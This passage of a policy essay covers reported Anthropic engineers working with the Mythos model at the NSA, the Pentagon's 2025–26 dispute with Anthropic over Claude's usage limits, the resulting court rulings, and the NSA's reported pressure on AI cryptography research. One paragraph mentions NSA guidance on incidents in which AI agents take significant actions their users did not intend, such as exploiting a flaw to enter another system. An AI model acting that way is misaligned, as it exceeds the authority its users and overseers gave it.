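The six or so Anthropic engineers reportedly working inside the NSA might see things that their colleagues at headquarters can't. An engineer adapting Mythos to examine routers could notice that analysts were storing flaws without submitting them for review. She would also understand the model's output better than most inspectors.

But the engineer's job is to make the tool work. In CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs regards the arrangement as normal for offensive programmes, because cleared contractors have always worked beside operators and only the tool has changed. He also said that agencies divide such programmes into tightly closed compartments. An engineer might therefore see one search and never learn what happened to the flaw it found, and secrecy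 rules would stop her from telling her employer about it.

I think embedded staff mostly help with deployment unless their terms also give them an oversight role. They could build the tool so that it automatically drafts a submission to the Equities Review Board for every confirmed flaw and requires analysts to give a reason for deleting a draft. They could also have a protected way to report problems to the NSA's inspector general. No public account of the engineers describes either arrangement.

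### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

The dispute over Claude is the best available test of whether a supplier can hold a government to limits. It began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

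On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

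The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. He made the formal designation on 3 March. A day later his under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

Michael's memo supporting the designation suggests that the Pentagon would resist a developer's attempts to monitor how an agency uses its model. Michael complained, among other things, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use, and the record shows no attempt to stop it. Michael also said Anthropic wanted "an approval role" in operations, because it had offered to consider exceptions to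 its two prohibitions if officials called for permission. If the Pentagon saw that question and that offer as threats, it is unlikely to welcome a supplier's request to inspect the NSA's logs.

Yet the NSA, which is part of the same department, was reportedly using Mythos by April. The reported use between April and June fell within the 180 days the department had given its offices to remove Anthropic's products, and Krell said the NSA had reportedly obtained an exemption. Either way, the agency adopted a new model from a supplier its parent department was removing, which suggests that a developer with an exceptional product has some bargaining power. There is no public sign that Anthropic used that power to ask for a rule on disclosing flaws.

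### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law Hegseth had cited, which concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system. That law did not let him forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

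Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from retaliation but did not give it a right to enforce its terms. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits. She wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and her ruling lets agencies end their contracts by lawful means. She also rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

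The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military AI during an active conflict.

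On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's report that quotes the opinion at length, gives the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that Anthropic's motives make no difference. It reasoned that although Anthropic had no remote switch, it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department could not keep using old models without updates.

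This reasoning weakens the developer's strongest remedy, which is to withhold the next model. Anthropic has bargaining power because it influences that model, and the majority counted this influence as part of the risk. A company that refused to supply a new version until the NSA disclosed the flaws it had found might face a similar designation, although the court did not consider such a case.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI. Lin had found that those views were the motive. The courts may have differed partly because her case also covered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower law, but her decision did not control the case under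 the 2018 act.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deceptive and subversive acts, and thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems to fit the law better, because the law lists sabotage and malicious functions alongside manipulation. It would also let a supplier state its limits openly without being treated as a security threat, while the government could still refuse to buy.

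The appeals ruling left Anthropic excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, and other suppliers now know that refusing to remove usage limits might get them excluded too. The ruling did not make such limits illegal, compel Anthropic to remove them, or test Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade association, is not neutral, since it had supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson raised much the same concern.

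On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

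### The NSA's growing role

The NSA was gaining influence over AI suppliers while the courts considered what a supplier may demand of the government. On 20 October the NSA announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center had joined CISA, a NIST centre and others in publishing guidance for organisations that train and test advanced AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". The guidance gives ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users did not intend, such as exploiting a flaw to enter another system.

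The centre is probably the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center under a new name. At the start of October, the NSA website still listed the older centre in the same place, under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with companies on defence. The October announcement describes defensive work but does not specify whether the centre's staff may pass information from companies to the agency's hackers.

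In December reporters described a more forceful role, but the only documented part is that AI companies told the government about the encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

The claim that officials tried to restrict the research rests on news reports:

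- On 6 December VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work. It was unclear whether all of them did. He wrote that they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the research.
- On 7 December Abdullahi (2026), in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research*, relayed a Reuters report that the agency was considering limits on the research.
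- On 8 December the NSA pushed back and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

The NSA has therefore denied the broad charge without settling the specific one. The accounts also differ, with VandeHei describing a request already made and Reuters describing limits under consideration. A request of some kind seems likely, but no official has confirmed one publicly.

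Asking a company to stop research differs from retaining a flaw, because in the reported cryptography case the companies made the discoveries themselves and told the government. A pause would keep the companies from learning how serious the weaknesses were or building a practical attack. If the research stopped before anyone found a usable flaw, the equities process would have nothing to review.

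A pause can protect the public if it keeps a dangerous method from thieves while organisations replace their encryption. It can also leave people exposed for longer, because a foreign laboratory may carry on and defenders won't know which systems to replace first. The NSA has interests on both sides, since it both breaks and protects codes. Its December warning to operators of national security systems suggests more concern with defence, because a faster change of encryption would reduce the value of any weakness it hoped to exploit. However, a later attack on the old encryption could still expose messages that spies had already recorded.

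VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, a developer that asks the NSA to accept a disclosure deadline is bargaining with an agency that can delay its next product. Congress has no product for the NSA to delay, so it is in a better position to impose the deadline.
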